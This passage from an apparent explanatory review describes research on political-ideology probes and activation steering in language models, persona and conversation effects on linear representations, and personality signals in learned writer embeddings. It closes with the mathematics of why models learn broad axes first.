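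At the end of each prompt, before the model had written anything, they recorded the output of every attention head. An attention head is a component that gathers information from earlier words in the text. These models have 32 layers with 32 heads each, or 1,024 heads, and each head outputs 128 numbers. For each head, Kim and colleagues fitted a ridge regression, which is a linear regression with the usual penalty on large weights. It finds the weights θ that minimize

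Σ (y − θ · x)² + λ |θ|²

where y is a lawmaker's DW-NOMINATE score, x is the head's output for that lawmaker, and λ is 1. Each probe learned from half of the lawmakers and predicted the scores of the other half, and then the halves traded places. The measure of success was the rank correlation, which is 1 if the probe puts the lawmakers in exactly the right order and close to 0 if its order is random.

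| Model | Best head | Best head, non-linear probe | Best 32 heads averaged | News outlets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 0.854 | 0.855 | 0.870 | 0.798 |
| Mistral | 0.846 | 0.838 | 0.864 | 0.764 |
| Vicuna | 0.861 | 0.872 | 0.885 | 0.720 |

Many attention heads in the middle layers reached about 0.8. Probes built from small neural networks, which can also fit curves, did hardly any better than the linear regressions, which is the evidence for calling political position a direction in the model's activations.

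The best of 1,024 probes will show a correlation above zero by luck alone. Kim and colleagues measured this effect by shuffling the scores among the lawmakers, which gave a correlation of about 0.15. They also replaced each score y with sin(10y), which rises and falls about three times between the most liberal and most conservative members. Probes on the best heads reached a correlation of only about 0.5 with these new scores, so the probes cannot fit just any pattern.

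### Recalled party membership

Each of these prompts contained a famous or fairly famous name. The training text surely included most of the lawmakers' party affiliations, and Kim and colleagues accept that it probably included DW-NOMINATE scores too. The probes might therefore be detecting a recalled fact about a person.

Party alone could produce a high correlation. If the two parties are equal in size and do not overlap, a list that gives every Democrat one score and every Republican another has a rank correlation of 0.87 with the true order. A regression gives each lawmaker a slightly different score, and if the differences within each party were random, the correlation would fall to 0.75. To reach 0.85, a probe that separates the parties perfectly also needs a correlation of about 0.4 within each party. The probes therefore probably capture some information about which Democrats are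 more liberal than others. But the models could be recalling even that, since newspapers constantly describe some members as progressives and others as moderates.

*Political Ideology in Large Language Models* (Nourji, 2026) repeated the experiment with a control prompt that asked the model to reverse the letters of the lawmaker's name instead of asking for a statement. The table gives the rank correlation for the best head and results for the European Parliament.

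| Prompt | Llama 2 | Llama 3.1 | Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement by a member of Congress, 2019–21 | 0.854 | 0.881 | 0.833 |
| Same members, letters of the name reversed | 0.771 | 0.682 | 0.692 |
| Statement by a member of the European Parliament, 1999–2004 | 0.415 | 0.667 | 0.458 |

The probes still reached 0.68 to 0.77 when the task was reversing letters, which has nothing to do with politics. Recalled party membership would give roughly the same scores. Asking for a statement raises the scores somewhat, but the name accounts for most of the result.

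Kim and colleagues give some reason to think that the direction is more general than a list of names. They had the models write essays on subjects such as immigration and abortion, then applied the lawmaker probes to each word. The readings were liberal where an essay described what immigrants contribute and conservative where it described the problems they might cause. These are selected examples, and the researchers leave a systematic test to later work.

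The second reason is that the probes also worked on news outlets. The researchers gave the models prompts such as "Fox News reported that" for 400 outlets that Ad Fontes Media had rated from left to right. Without any retraining, the probes' scores correlated with those ratings at 0.72 to 0.80. Outlets don't vote in Congress, so the probes must have found something that politicians and outlets have in common. That common feature may still be reputation, because a model can recall that Fox News is conservative as easily as it can recall that Ted Cruz is a Republican.

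The direction also carries over to images. In a master's thesis, *Probing Political Ideology in Large Language Models*, Zhang (2026) applied a direction trained on text to official portraits of 550 members of Congress, using a Qwen model that accepts images. The portraits' scores correlated with DW-NOMINATE at 0.54, and the scores for images members had posted on Twitter, averaged by member, correlated at 0.58. Zhang concedes that the model may recognize some of the faces, which would make the portraits another test of recall.

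### The European Parliament

Nourji's European labels came from applying NOMINATE to the votes of 695 members of the European Parliament. The probes predicted these labels much less well than they predicted the American scores, as the table shows. Probes for members of Congress from the same years reached 0.80 to 0.87, so the age of the data does not explain the difference.

Nourji suggests that the models were trained on less text about these politicians, especially in English, and that left and right in a parliament of 15 countries may not match the American division. A model can also score well on Congress just by telling two parties apart, whereas for the European Parliament it has to put many party groups in order. Kim and colleagues had already warned that a single line might describe less polarized systems poorly.

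The heads that predicted best were nonetheless largely the same for American and European politics. Nourji ranked all the heads in each model by their accuracy, and the American and European rankings correlated at 0.85 to 0.92. Each correlated at only 0.48 to 0.62 with the ranking from the letter-reversal prompts. Nourji concludes that the models represent the two political systems in partly shared ways.

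This overlap is suggestive, but both prompts ask for a statement by a named politician, so heads that carry any kind of biographical fact may rank high in both. Ranking the heads by how well they predict members' ages would show whether the overlap is specific to politics. Nourji also trained separate probes for the two parliaments, so the result is about which heads carry the information and doesn't show whether the European left–right direction within a head matches the American one.

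### Party in congressional tweets

Probing text without a name attached mostly avoids the problem of recall. In *The Amplifying Mirror*, Tam (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B the text of 190,491 tweets that members of Congress posted between 2016 and 2023. Tam recorded the 4,096 activations in every layer at each tweet's last word fragment, then trained a logistic regression for each layer to predict the author's party.

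In the first few layers, the probes did little better than chance. Their AUC passed 0.92 by layer 14 and was 0.945 at layer 18, or 0.935 when Tam tested the probe on tweets left out of its training. Llama evidently computes something closely related to party from the text. Two simpler methods did far worse. Scoring the tweets along the line from the average Democratic tweet to the average Republican one gave an AUC of 0.715. When Tam asked the model directly which party the author belonged to, it was right 64.4% of the time.

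#### The difference between the party averages

The model may represent partisanship in several dimensions, as Tam infers from the first gap, but the gap does not require this, because the trained probe is also a single direction. An invented example with two activations shows how one direction can succeed where another fails.

| Tweet | First activation | Second activation | First minus second |
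|---|---|---|---|
| Republican, about farming | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Democrat, about farming | 2 | 3 | −1 |
| Republican, about health | −2 | −3 | 1 |
| Democrat, about health | −4 | −3 | −1 |

The average Republican tweet has activations of 1 and 0, and the average Democratic tweet has −1 and 0, so the line between the averages depends only on the first activation. Scoring tweets along this line ranks the Republican higher in three of the four pairs, for an AUC of 0.75. The exception is the pair in which the Democrat writes about farming and the Republican writes about health. A trained probe can subtract the second activation from the first, which removes the effect of the subject and leaves only the effect of party, for an AUC of 1.

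In this example, principal component analysis would assign 97% of the variation to a component that almost entirely reflects the tweet's subject. Party can be identified perfectly, but nearly all the information about it is in the other component, which accounts for 3% of the variation. Tam's results look similar. One weighted sum of activations separates the parties well, but finding it requires labels because other differences between tweets are much larger than the difference between the parties.

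Tam also tried to break the direction into parts with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild activations from a small number of features. This one could use 64 of its 32,768 features at a time and was trained without party labels. A probe on these features reached an AUC of 0.911 at layer 18. Of the ten features with the most weight, five were recognizable partisan themes. One responded to complaints about the tax authorities, immigration enforcement and censorship, and another to appeals for voting rights. For each of these two, the thirty tweets that activated it most all came from one party. But another of the ten responded to angry language from either side. The direction therefore seems to combine many talking points, much as the regressions on Facebook Likes combined many weak predictors.

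#### What the model answers when asked

The second gap is smaller than it looks, because 64.4% is an accuracy and 0.945 is an AUC. If the probe's scores for each party follow bell curves of equal width, its AUC corresponds to an accuracy of about 87%. As Tam points out, many tweets, such as Senator Rand Paul's yearly "Happy Festivus", have no partisan content, and having to pick a party for them lowers accuracy more than it lowers AUC.

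A gap of more than twenty percentage points remains, and Tam concludes that the model encodes more about party than its answers show. The probe may also have learned associations that the model never connects to party. With so many labeled tweets, it can learn which phrases and subjects each party's members favored in those years, even if the model represents only the phrases. The tweets come from a limited number of politicians, so unless the training and test sets contain different people, the probe can also use the writing habits of individual politicians.

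### Steering and other tasks

A probe can't show that a model uses what it encodes, so Kim and colleagues also tried steering the model. As it wrote each word, they changed the output x of the most predictive heads to x + ασθ, where σ is the usual spread of the head's activations and α sets the strength. Positive values of α should make the text more conservative. They generated 1,134 short statements on nine issues with α between −30 and 30. They had GPT-4o rate the statements' political slant, after checking that its ratings agreed with those of ten people with differing politics.

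The correlation between α and the rated slant was 0.61 for Llama 2, 0.40 for Mistral and 0.38 for Vicuna. Steering worked best on immigration and abortion and least well on free speech and trust in science. It sometimes produced contradictory answers. When steered to the right, Llama 2 wrote that people should be able to marry whomever they choose, regardless of gender, and then that marriage should be between a man and a woman. Changes to the early and middle layers were effective, while changes to later ones did almost nothing, so a probe may be able to read ideology from a layer where the model no longer uses it.

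Tam steered Llama 3.1 along a political direction at layer 18 as it completed 150 openings on disputed issues. For "Medicare for All would", steering left produced praise for universal coverage, while steering right produced "a nightmare for taxpayers" and a made-up quotation attributed to a real Republican congressman. Steering also changed the model's advice on where to live (Portland and Seattle when steered left, Omaha and Tulsa when steered right) but not on which car to buy. The effect was reversed in one published example, about adding seats to the Supreme Court, where steering left produced a warning about a threat to democracy and steering right produced a defense of the idea.

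Removing the direction did not make the model neutral. Without it, Llama's responses took the conservative view that Medicare for All is a step back for patients, but still opposed repealing Obamacare. Tam suggests that other directions also encode partisanship, or that later layers restore what the intervention removed.

*Probing Political Ideology in Large Language Models* (Zhang, 2025), which the thesis extends, tested whether Kim's direction affects other political tasks. The first task was to judge whether each of 240 policy statements leaned liberal or conservative. Llama 2 labeled most of the statements conservative when steered left and liberal when steered right, as if judging them from its new position. Qwen 2.5 usually did the same, and Llama 3.1 usually did the opposite, but changing the number of steered heads could reverse the effect in both Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1.

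In the second task, the model had to say whether a liberal or a conservative would vote for Joe Biden or Donald Trump. The model chose Biden for the liberal voter almost regardless of steering. Steering Llama 2 to the right made it more likely to choose Biden for the conservative voter. Zhang proposes that voting depends on representations other than this direction, or that safety training interferes. Zhang also suggests that telling the model to answer as a liberal may fix its state too firmly for steering to change. In a third task, rewriting statements in neutral language, steering Llama 2 in either direction shifted the supposedly neutral text the same way.

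One direction may also combine several kinds of political difference. Hu, Yang and colleagues built separate directions for economic, diplomatic, civil and social questions in eight open models (*Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models*, 2025). In Llama 3, the activations for right-wing statements about markets were mixed with those for left-wing statements about civil liberty. Members of Congress who favor free markets also tend to be conservative on social questions, so training a probe on their scores does little to separate economic views from social ones.

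Political issues are connected inside language models. Zhang, Yang and colleagues report in *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models* that training a model on one political topic also changes its stance on others. Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models*, steered models' political answers in several languages with a simple intervention on activations.

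### Personas and conversations

A direction found under one set of prompts may relate differently to other concepts under another. In *Persona Perspectives*, Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026) told Llama 3.1 8B to respond as a liberal Democrat, a conservative Republican or a helpful assistant, or gave it no instruction. Under each condition, they computed activations for 9,493 common words and built 33 axes from antonyms, including good–bad and liberal–conservative.

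With no instruction, a word's position on the liberal–conservative axis was almost uncorrelated with its position on the good–bad axis (0.02). Under the liberal persona, words closer to the liberal end were also closer to the good end (a correlation of 0.75), while under the conservative persona, words closer to the conservative end were closer to the good end (0.79). Most other relations changed little. For example, kind–cruel stayed close to good–bad throughout.

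Seven other models changed in similar ways. The changes also correlated, at 0.64 on average, with the differences between word2vec embeddings trained on liberal and on conservative news, podcasts and campaign emails. So a one-sentence instruction has some of the effect of training a model on one side's writing.

The researchers also trained probes for truth and morality on uncontroversial statements, without a persona. The truth probes remained at least 88% accurate on ordinary facts under either persona, but their readings on disputed claims shifted to match the persona. For example, when the model played a conservative, the typical probability of truth the probes assigned to claims that liberals usually endorse fell well below 50%. The researchers did not test a fixed political probe this way. They built a new liberal–conservative axis for each persona, so their results show that the axis's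 relation to other concepts changes, but not how well Kim's or Tam's probe would work on a model playing a partisan.

Conversations can have a similar effect without an explicit instruction. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, trained a probe on Google's Gemma 3 27B to distinguish factual from false answers to yes-or-no questions. They then gave the model a scripted conversation in which a chatbot discusses its own consciousness. By the end, the probe scored false answers about the model's consciousness as more factual than true ones, while its scores for basic science stayed roughly the same. When the script had two chatbots argue about whether they were conscious, the scores flipped back and forth as the speaker changed. A science fiction story about a conscious model had much less effect, which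 suggests that the role the model plays matters more than the subject.

In some of these conversations, steering along the same direction had opposite effects at different points. A direction for ethics also reversed after the user declared an "opposite day" and the script included a few inverted answers. Lampinen and colleagues did not test politics, but their results suggest that a political probe trained on short prompts may not keep its meaning through a long chat.

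### Whether ideology is a dominant axis

The main objection to calling political position a dominant axis is that researchers used labels to find all these directions. Kim, Nourji and Zhang used scores computed from votes, Tam used party membership, and Kozlowski and colleagues chose the antonyms. A probe can be accurate even when the axis is small, as with the smokers identified by a single ballot question, and successful steering doesn't show that an axis is large either.

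Hu and colleagues used principal components in one of their methods. They took a left-wing and a right-wing statement on the same topic, subtracted the activations for one from those for the other, and found the first principal component of many such differences. The subtraction removes most of what the two statements share, including their topic, and leaves largely the left-right contrast that the researchers put there. The method therefore can't be used to tell how large that contrast is in ordinary activations.

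Political scientists usually work without labels. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) takes the same approach. It has models vote on bills and answer survey questions, then places them in a common space with real legislators, judges and voters. That analysis uses the models' answers, not their activations. No published study appears to have found political ideology among the largest components of a language model's activations without using political labels. Tam's autoencoder comes closest. It learned partisan themes without labels, but Tam needed labels to pick them out of 32,768 features.

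Tam's figures put a rough limit on how much of the variation along the largest principal component at layer 18 party can account for. If the tweets are split evenly between the parties, and each party's scores on the line between the party averages follow a bell curve of the same width, an AUC of 0.715 means that party accounts for about 14% of the variation along that line. Party's share of the variation along the largest component can't be higher than that. If that component tracked party closely, the party averages would be far apart on it, and the line between them would separate the tweets well too. So even among tweets by politicians, the largest component is not mainly about party. The limit is looser for smaller components, and party could still dominate one of those.

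A researcher could easily test directly whether ideology is a dominant axis in the model. Kim's 552 prompts differ only in the politician's name, so the researcher could compute the principal components of the activations at the end of each prompt and check whether the first few order the lawmakers from left to right. Fame, gender or the length of the name might come first. If ideology came first, it would be a dominant axis among members of Congress, whose work divides them into two parties. The choice of whom to include would explain much of that result, as with the political pages on Facebook.

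## People's own writing

Other people had written about both Kim's lawmakers and Geng's fictional characters. Most people write about other things, such as work, football or a broken car, but a model that predicts their text might still do better if it could distinguish anxious writers from calm ones. In the most direct test so far, a model learned writers' personality traits without labels, but these traits were not the main differences it learned between writers.

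### A vector for each writer

Cho and Cheong (2026), in *Personality Latents*, used posts and essays by 11,867 people, 80% of them for training. Each person in the training set gets a vector of 128 numbers, random at first. A small network called an adapter turns the vector into 24 artificial word embeddings, which go before a prompt to Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. Qwen then predicts one of that person's posts, word by word. Training adjusts the vectors and the adapter but leaves Qwen unchanged. The vectors have the same role as the short lists in matrix factorization, with a language model in place of the dot product.

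For each person, training minimizes

L + max(0, 0.15 + L − L′) + 0.01 |z|²

where z is the person's vector, L is the error in predicting their post with that vector, and L′ is the error with someone else's. Without the second term, the adapter could learn one prefix that suits everybody and ignore the vectors. If L is 3.00 and L′ is 3.05, this term adds a penalty of 0.10, which disappears once the other person's vector does worse by at least 0.15. The last term is the usual penalty on large numbers.

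For people outside the training set, a second network estimates a vector from their posts, and sixty more training steps on those posts can refine it. None of this uses personality labels.

### Traits that labels can find

Most of the writers (8,608) had reported their Myers–Briggs type on a forum. Myers–Briggs, a popular personality test, puts people in one of two categories on each of four axes. Cho and Cheong trained linear probes to predict the categories from the vectors of people left out of training.

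| Myers–Briggs axis | AUC of the probe |
|---|---|
| Thinking–feeling | 0.741 |
| Extraversion–introversion | 0.687 |
| Judging–perceiving | 0.647 |
| Sensing–intuition | 0.644 |

All four traits are decodable. Their directions are also nearly at right angles, so the probes did not find the same difference four times.

Cho and Cheong then computed the ten largest principal components of the vectors, without using labels, and correlated each with the four axes. None of the forty correlations was statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. They conclude that the vectors contain personality, but that it is not one of the main ways they differ. No component stands out the way the first axis does in Congress, since the first three together explain only 22.6% of the variance.

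The conclusion is less secure for thinking–feeling. Its correlation with the second component was 0.393, the strongest of the forty. With the 120 forum users in the test group, a correlation that large would normally pass the correction easily, so the analysis may have used fewer people. If both categories are equally common and their scores follow bell curves, 0.393 corresponds to an AUC of about 0.73. The second component alone would then separate the two groups almost as well as the probe did. But the labels account for only 15% of the variation along this component. The component may mainly reflect something else that differs between the groups, such as gender (more women than men report a feeling type) or the subjects they write about.

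The vectors also affect what Qwen writes. Cho and Cheong gave Qwen each person's vector and had it answer interview questions. They then scored the answers with a classifier trained on real people's posts. The classifier's AUC averaged 0.782 across the four axes, compared with 0.468 when they gave Qwen the vector of another person chosen at random.

Results for the Big Five were much weaker. Cho and Cheong tried several methods, including five rival ones, on 120 essay writers and 120 Reddit users who had taken Big Five tests. No method exceeded an AUC of 0.601 for the essay writers or a correlation of 0.208 for the Reddit users. They acknowledge that Myers–Briggs types have less scientific support than the Big Five and that people had reported their own types. The forum users were also an unusual group, since 53% of them had one of three types (INFP, INFJ or INTP) out of sixteen, all three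 introverted and intuitive. A trait that varies little within a sample is unlikely to produce a large axis there, so extraversion might rank higher among a broader range of writers.

### What separates writers most

Cho and Cheong do not report what their largest components represent, but other studies of people's writing suggest what they might be. Kulkarni, Kern and colleagues (2018), in *Latent human traits in the language of social media*, applied factor analysis to the words of 49,139 American Facebook users. They kept five factors to compare them with the Big Five, although a standard test suggested three.

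One factor reflected how teenagers write. Another ran from swearing to words about family, work and relaxation. A third picked out phrases such as "paste this", from messages that users copied into their own statuses. Before rotation, such phrases marked several factors. People's scores on the third factor were less stable over time than on the others, and Kulkarni and colleagues suspect that it captures being new to Facebook rather than a lasting trait.

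The other two factors were closer to personality. High scorers on both tended to say they had a rich vocabulary. Those who scored high on one also liked philosophy and TED talks, while those who scored high on the other tended to vote for liberal candidates. Both factors resemble openness. Swearing went with low conscientiousness. These axes therefore partly reflect personality, but none of them is simply one of the Big Five traits.

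The factors also predict different things from a personality questionnaire. The table gives correlations between predicted and actual values.

| Outcome | Age and gender | Big Five questionnaire | Five language factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.28 | 0.04 | 0.36 |
| Intelligence test | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.36 |
| Satisfaction with life | 0.05 | 0.49 | 0.17 |
| Depression | 0.10 | 0.41 | 0.29 |

The language factors predict income and intelligence better than the questionnaire does, but the questionnaire is better at predicting how people feel. It has an advantage there because those outcomes also come from questionnaires. When Kulkarni and colleagues removed the effects of age and gender from the words, geography and ethnicity became more visible, including in a factor marked by words such as "india" and "world-cup".

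Twitter users differ in similar ways. *Learning Representations of Social Media Users* (2018) grouped users by the principal components of their text and collected readers' descriptions of the groups. The readers mentioned language, gender, age, and whether an account was personal or professional. Researchers had already used labels to link such differences to words. For example, *Personality, Gender, and Age in the Language of Social Media* (Schwartz, Eichstaedt and colleagues, 2013) found that neurotic people use the phrase "sick of" disproportionately often.

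Other models learn author vectors by placing texts by the same person close together and texts by different people far apart. One of them, LUAR, supplies the input to the network that estimates vectors for new people in Cho and Cheong's method. These models are supposed to learn style, but they also learn subject matter. Recent versions of the survey *Authorship identification under domain shift* (2023) describe a model that predicted whether two texts had the same author with an AUC of 0.79. The AUC fell to 0.58 when the texts by different authors came from the same conversation, because their subject no longer distinguished them.

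Two studies find a larger role for style. *Latent Space Interpretation for Stylistic Analysis and Explainable Authorship Attribution* (2024) reports that distances between authors in a version of LUAR track both topic and style, but style more closely. *Consistent yet Contextual* (2026) concludes that style organizes the dominant directions of another author model, SADIRI. This evidence is indirect, because the study compares how six models spread their variance over their components, and two models can have the same spread while representing different things. *Can Authorship Representation Learning Capture Stylistic Features?* (2023) warns that it may be impossible to separate style from topic completely. Style is also distinct from temperament, since two equally anxious people can punctuate quite differently.

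### Codes learned from a game

*PsyWorld* (Qin, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) studied behavior in a computer game and also found no clear link between what its model learned and the players' questionnaire answers. The data came from 313 people who moved through virtual rooms collecting coins. The model assigns each moment one of 128 codes, learned from changes in the game, as a step toward predicting what will happen next and what the player will do. It predicted the next action correctly 90.4% of the time, compared with 73.9% for always guessing the most common action.

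The model used 19 codes. Qin and colleagues tested whether people's use of each code correlated with their scores on seven psychological scales, which made 133 tests. None remained significant after correction for multiple testing, and the most promising correlations were only about 0.11 to 0.19. With roughly 297 people per test, a correlation had to exceed about 0.2 to remain significant, so the study gives good evidence against strong links but not against weak ones.

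It is also a weak test of whether personality emerges. The model receives each player's questionnaire results as input, so the codes don't have to carry the same information. The codes describe moments in a game rather than whole people, and the questionnaires measure stress, anxiety, depression and motivation, not the Big Five.

### Life records and laboratory choices

Official records cover more of a person's life than posts do. *Using Sequences of Life-events to Predict Human Lives* (Savcisens et al., 2023) describes life2vec, a model trained on the records of 2.3 million people in Denmark. Each life is a sequence of entries for jobs, income, addresses and diagnoses, and the model learns to fill in hidden entries and detect events that are out of order.

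The embeddings of these entries group mainly by type, such as health, occupation or municipality. The model received 100 income levels as arbitrary symbols, yet training put them in order from lowest to highest, and it did the same for years of birth. Prediction clearly produced this structure without labels, but the structure concerns entries in the records, not differences among people. The inputs also included sex, year of birth and country of origin.

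The model forms its vectors for people only in a second stage of training, when it learns to predict a particular outcome. Vectors trained to predict death are therefore ordered from low to high risk. Savcisens and colleagues also trained the model on 9,794 people's answers to four questions about extraversion. It outscored a simpler neural network on all four, but the difference was clear on only two. This shows that answers about extraversion can be partly predicted from official records. Because the model was trained on those answers, the result doesn't show whether extraversion would have emerged without that training.

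*LifeSentence* (Liu, Xi and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer model that writes out likely future events for people in a German survey. Its predictions reproduce the higher incomes of educated people, the gap between men's and women's wages, and the fall in mothers' earnings after childbirth. Liu and colleagues found these patterns in the model's output rather than among its internal axes. Some of the patterns may also come from the language model they started with, whose training text probably described all three.

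Centaur is a version of Llama 3.1 70B trained to predict people's choices in psychology experiments. Its data cover 10.7 million choices by more than 60,000 people in 160 experiments. Because it reads one participant's session at a time, it could infer from someone's earlier choices that they are cautious. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* compares Centaur's activations with brain scans of 94 people, but that comparison does not involve personality.

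Experiments on similar models suggest that their predictions depend mostly on the task. In *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, Oh and Gobet (2026) hid the content of what participants saw and the feedback they received, but kept their past choices. This removed 75.7% of what the models had learned. But the figure doesn't measure how much individual differences matter, because the models also need the hidden information to infer traits from past choices. For example, a model can't infer how cautious someone is from ten choices of option B without information about which option was safe.

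Telling a model about the participant also helps little. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, gave models facts such as age, gender, education and questionnaire scores, where available, before asking them to predict each person's responses. The effect ranged from −0.02 to 0.02 standard deviations. It was just as small in experiments on development, where age is known to affect behavior, so the models probably fail to use some useful information.

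### Why temperament comes out small

The main reason personality ranks low is probably that subject matter improves predictions more. If knowing that a writer is a nurse raises the probability of the word "ward" from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 500, the prediction improves by log 20, or about 3.0. If knowing that a writer is outgoing raises the probability of "party" from 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 4,000, the gain is log 1.25, or about 0.22. It would take more than thirteen words like "party" to match the gain from "ward".

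An experiment with Bible translations supports this explanation. According to *Authorship identification under domain shift*, a network was trained to tell styles apart in texts where the content also revealed the answer. Its accuracy fell from 94.9% to 55.3%, close to chance, when the content no longer helped. A network trained without this shortcut reached 87.4%, so style was learnable, but the first network had relied on content because it was available.

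Another possible reason is that each post is too short to reveal much about its writer. In one German benchmark, systems for checking authorship scored about 0.78 out of 1 on 25-word texts and almost 1 on 900-word texts. Short posts make a weak signal harder to detect, but they also obscure a writer's usual subjects, so length does not fully explain why personality ranks below those subjects. The Big Five were also hard to predict for Cho and Cheong's writers, who each contributed one long essay.

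Noisy labels make every trait's correlations look weaker, as they did for personality on Facebook. If reported types correlate at 0.7 with the underlying trait, a true correlation of 0.56 between that trait and a component would appear as 0.39. Thinking–feeling could therefore have a larger share of the second component than the data show. But the same noise affects the probes, so it can't explain why a probe can detect a trait that the components don't capture. It also can't explain why phrases such as "paste this" formed a factor on Facebook, because that analysis didn't use labels.

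Developers can make traits more prominent by training on them directly. In *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour*, Ye, Huo and colleagues (2026) trained a model, Chiron, to score people on 109 psychological characteristics from their writing and questionnaire answers. On nine characteristics, its scores correlated with people's own reports at 0.390 on average, compared with 0.320 to 0.353 for leading general models. Facebook Likes predicted openness and extraversion about as well. Chiron's scores leave about 85% of the variation in people's reports unexplained.

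## What the cases share and why prediction favors broad traits

The eight cases differ in what the researchers removed from the data before looking for axes, and in whether they needed labels to find the axes.

| Case | What the model predicts | Removed first | Labels used to find axes | Largest axis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roll calls in Congress | Yea or nay | Nearly unanimous votes | No | Left–right position, hard to separate from party |
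| Netflix ratings | Stars | Average, film biases, user biases | No | Crude comedy and horror to serious drama |
| Facebook Likes | Pages a person liked | Rarely liked pages, people with few Likes | No | Probably how many popular pages a person liked |
| Community Notes | Helpfulness ratings | Baseline, rater terms, note terms | No | Left–right in the United States, attitude to elites in Argentina |
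| Word embeddings | Neighboring words | Meetings expected by chance | No | Word frequency or a topic (good–bad came fifth in one study) |
| Characters in language models | Words in a text | Average character, or the opposite trait | Only to choose the traits and roles | Competence, warmth or likeness to the assistant |
| Politics in language models | Next word | Nothing | Yes | Unknown |
| People's own writing | Next word in a person's posts | Nothing | No | Unidentified, with no clear match to a personality trait |

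Congress and Community Notes are the only cases where the largest axis clearly corresponds to a trait of real people. Their models have separate terms for how widely acceptable each bill or note is, and most of what people voted on or rated was politically disputed. In the other cases, the largest axis reflects something else (such as popularity or subject matter), describes fictional characters, or is unknown.

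### Many weak influences and a few strong ones

The size of an axis depends on how many choices a trait affects and how strongly it affects them. Suppose a trait affects n choices, making every pair correlate at r. The n-by-n table of correlations has 1 on the diagonal and r everywhere else. The variance along a principal component of this table is called its eigenvalue. Each choice contributes a variance of 1, so the eigenvalues add up to n.

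An axis that gives every choice the same weight is one of the components. Multiplying the table by these equal weights gives the same total in every row, made up of 1 for the choice itself and r for each of the other n − 1 choices. The weights therefore stay equal, and the eigenvalue is the factor by which they grow:

1 + (n − 1)r

Each of the other components has an eigenvalue of 1 − r. The largest eigenvalue is 10.9 for a hundred choices that correlate at 0.1, and 4.2 for five choices that correlate at 0.8. If a table contains both groups, the trait with a weak influence on a hundred choices produces the larger axis. If it influenced only 33 choices, the two axes would be equal. A trait can make some choices more likely and others less likely without changing the size of its axis, because swapping "yes" and "no" for a choice changes only the sign of that choice's weight.

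Language models minimize a different error, based on the logarithm of the probability they give to what people wrote, but a similar rule applies. Suppose people fall into two equal groups and each choice is a yes or a no, with each answer equally common overall. If any two choices correlate at 0.1, one group says yes 66% of the time and the other 34%. Knowing a person's group then improves the log probability of a hundred such choices by about 5.1 in total. For five choices that correlate at 0.8, the groups say yes 95% and 5% of the time, and the improvement is 2.4.

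The broadest trait doesn't always produce the largest axis, because r is the square of the trait's own correlation with each choice. If that correlation falls by half, the trait must affect about four times as many choices to produce an axis of the same size. The table below compares four invented influences. The first acts on a set of 1,000 roll calls. The other three act on a set of 1,000 Facebook pages, and each affects different pages. The last column gives the correlation between the trait and the sum of the choices it affects, which is √(nr / (1 + (n − 1)r)).

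| Influence | Choices affected | r | Size of axis | Share of variation | Correlation of sum with trait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideology in a legislature | 800 | 0.50 | 400.5 | 40% | 0.999 |
| Support for one football club | 20 | 0.50 | 10.5 | 1.1% | 0.98 |
| Gender | 400 | 0.02 | 9.0 | 0.9% | 0.94 |
| Temperament | 100 | 0.01 | 2.0 | 0.2% | 0.71 |

Ideology dominates in the legislature because it is both broad and strong. Gender can be decoded almost perfectly from the pages, yet its axis is slightly smaller than the one for a single football club. Labels make it possible to combine 400 weak hints about gender, but someone looking only at the largest axes would find the football fans first. This fits the real Likes, which predict gender well even though it is spread over many components.

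Temperament is at a disadvantage in both respects. Even when people rated personality directly, the first component explained only about 7% of the variation in the 435 adjectives that Cutler and Condon analyzed. A component that size would appear if every pair of adjectives correlated at just under 0.07. Most other records also reflect age, occupation and interests, which affect more of the recorded choices than temperament does.

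### How a model comes to keep the large axes

A model with few numbers per person can't represent every influence. Eckart and Young's result identifies the best axes to keep but doesn't explain how training would find them. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, cover this for deep linear networks, which have several layers of weights but no nonlinear functions between them. If the middle layer has room for only ten axes, the only stable solutions keep the ten largest. Training can slow down near a solution that keeps a different ten, but every such solution is unstable, so a small disturbance is enough to move training away.

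The penalty on large numbers also favors large axes. In the simplest case, where the table is complete and the penalty is λ times the sum of squares of all the numbers in the lists, the best solution subtracts λ from every singular value and drops any axis whose singular value would fall to zero or below. The four-voter table has singular values of 3.46 and 2. If λ is 1, they become 2.46 and 1. If λ is 2, the first becomes 1.46 and the second axis disappears, even though the model has room for it and that axis predicts issue 4 perfectly.

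Random variation in the data also hides weak patterns. In *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018), a network learns which features belong to which objects. One category consists of K objects that tend to share L features, in a table of N objects and F features. An object in the category has each of these features with probability p, and all other features occur with probability q. The network can learn the category only if

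[(p − q)² / (q(1 − q))] × KL / √(NF) > 1

Suppose the objects are 1,000 people and the features are 1,600 pages they can like. Each member of a group of 40 people has a 40% chance of liking each of 40 pages, and the chance is 10% for every other pairing of a person and a page. The left side is then 1.26, so the network finds the group. If the group had 30 people, the left side would be 0.95 and the network would learn nothing about the group. A researcher with a list of its members could still recognize the pattern in the raw data.

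### Broad distinctions come first

The 2013 paper also explains the order in which a network learns its axes. In a network with two layers of weights, the signal for each axis passes through a weight a in the first layer and a weight b in the second, and the network has learned the axis when their product reaches the singular value s. Training changes a at a rate of b(s − ab) and b at a rate of a(s − ab). Because each weight's growth depends on the size of the other, and both start near zero, nothing much happens at first. Then they reinforce each other and the product rises quickly to s. The time required is

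t = (τ/s) ln(s/ε)

where ε is the starting size of the product and τ sets the unit of time. If τ is 1 and ε is 0.001, an axis of size 10 takes 0.9 units and an axis of size 1 takes 6.9. The word2vec-like models learn their axes in the same order for the same reason. In a network with only one layer of weights, the time is τ ln(s/ε), or 9.2 and 6.9 units for the same two axes, so large axes have no head start.

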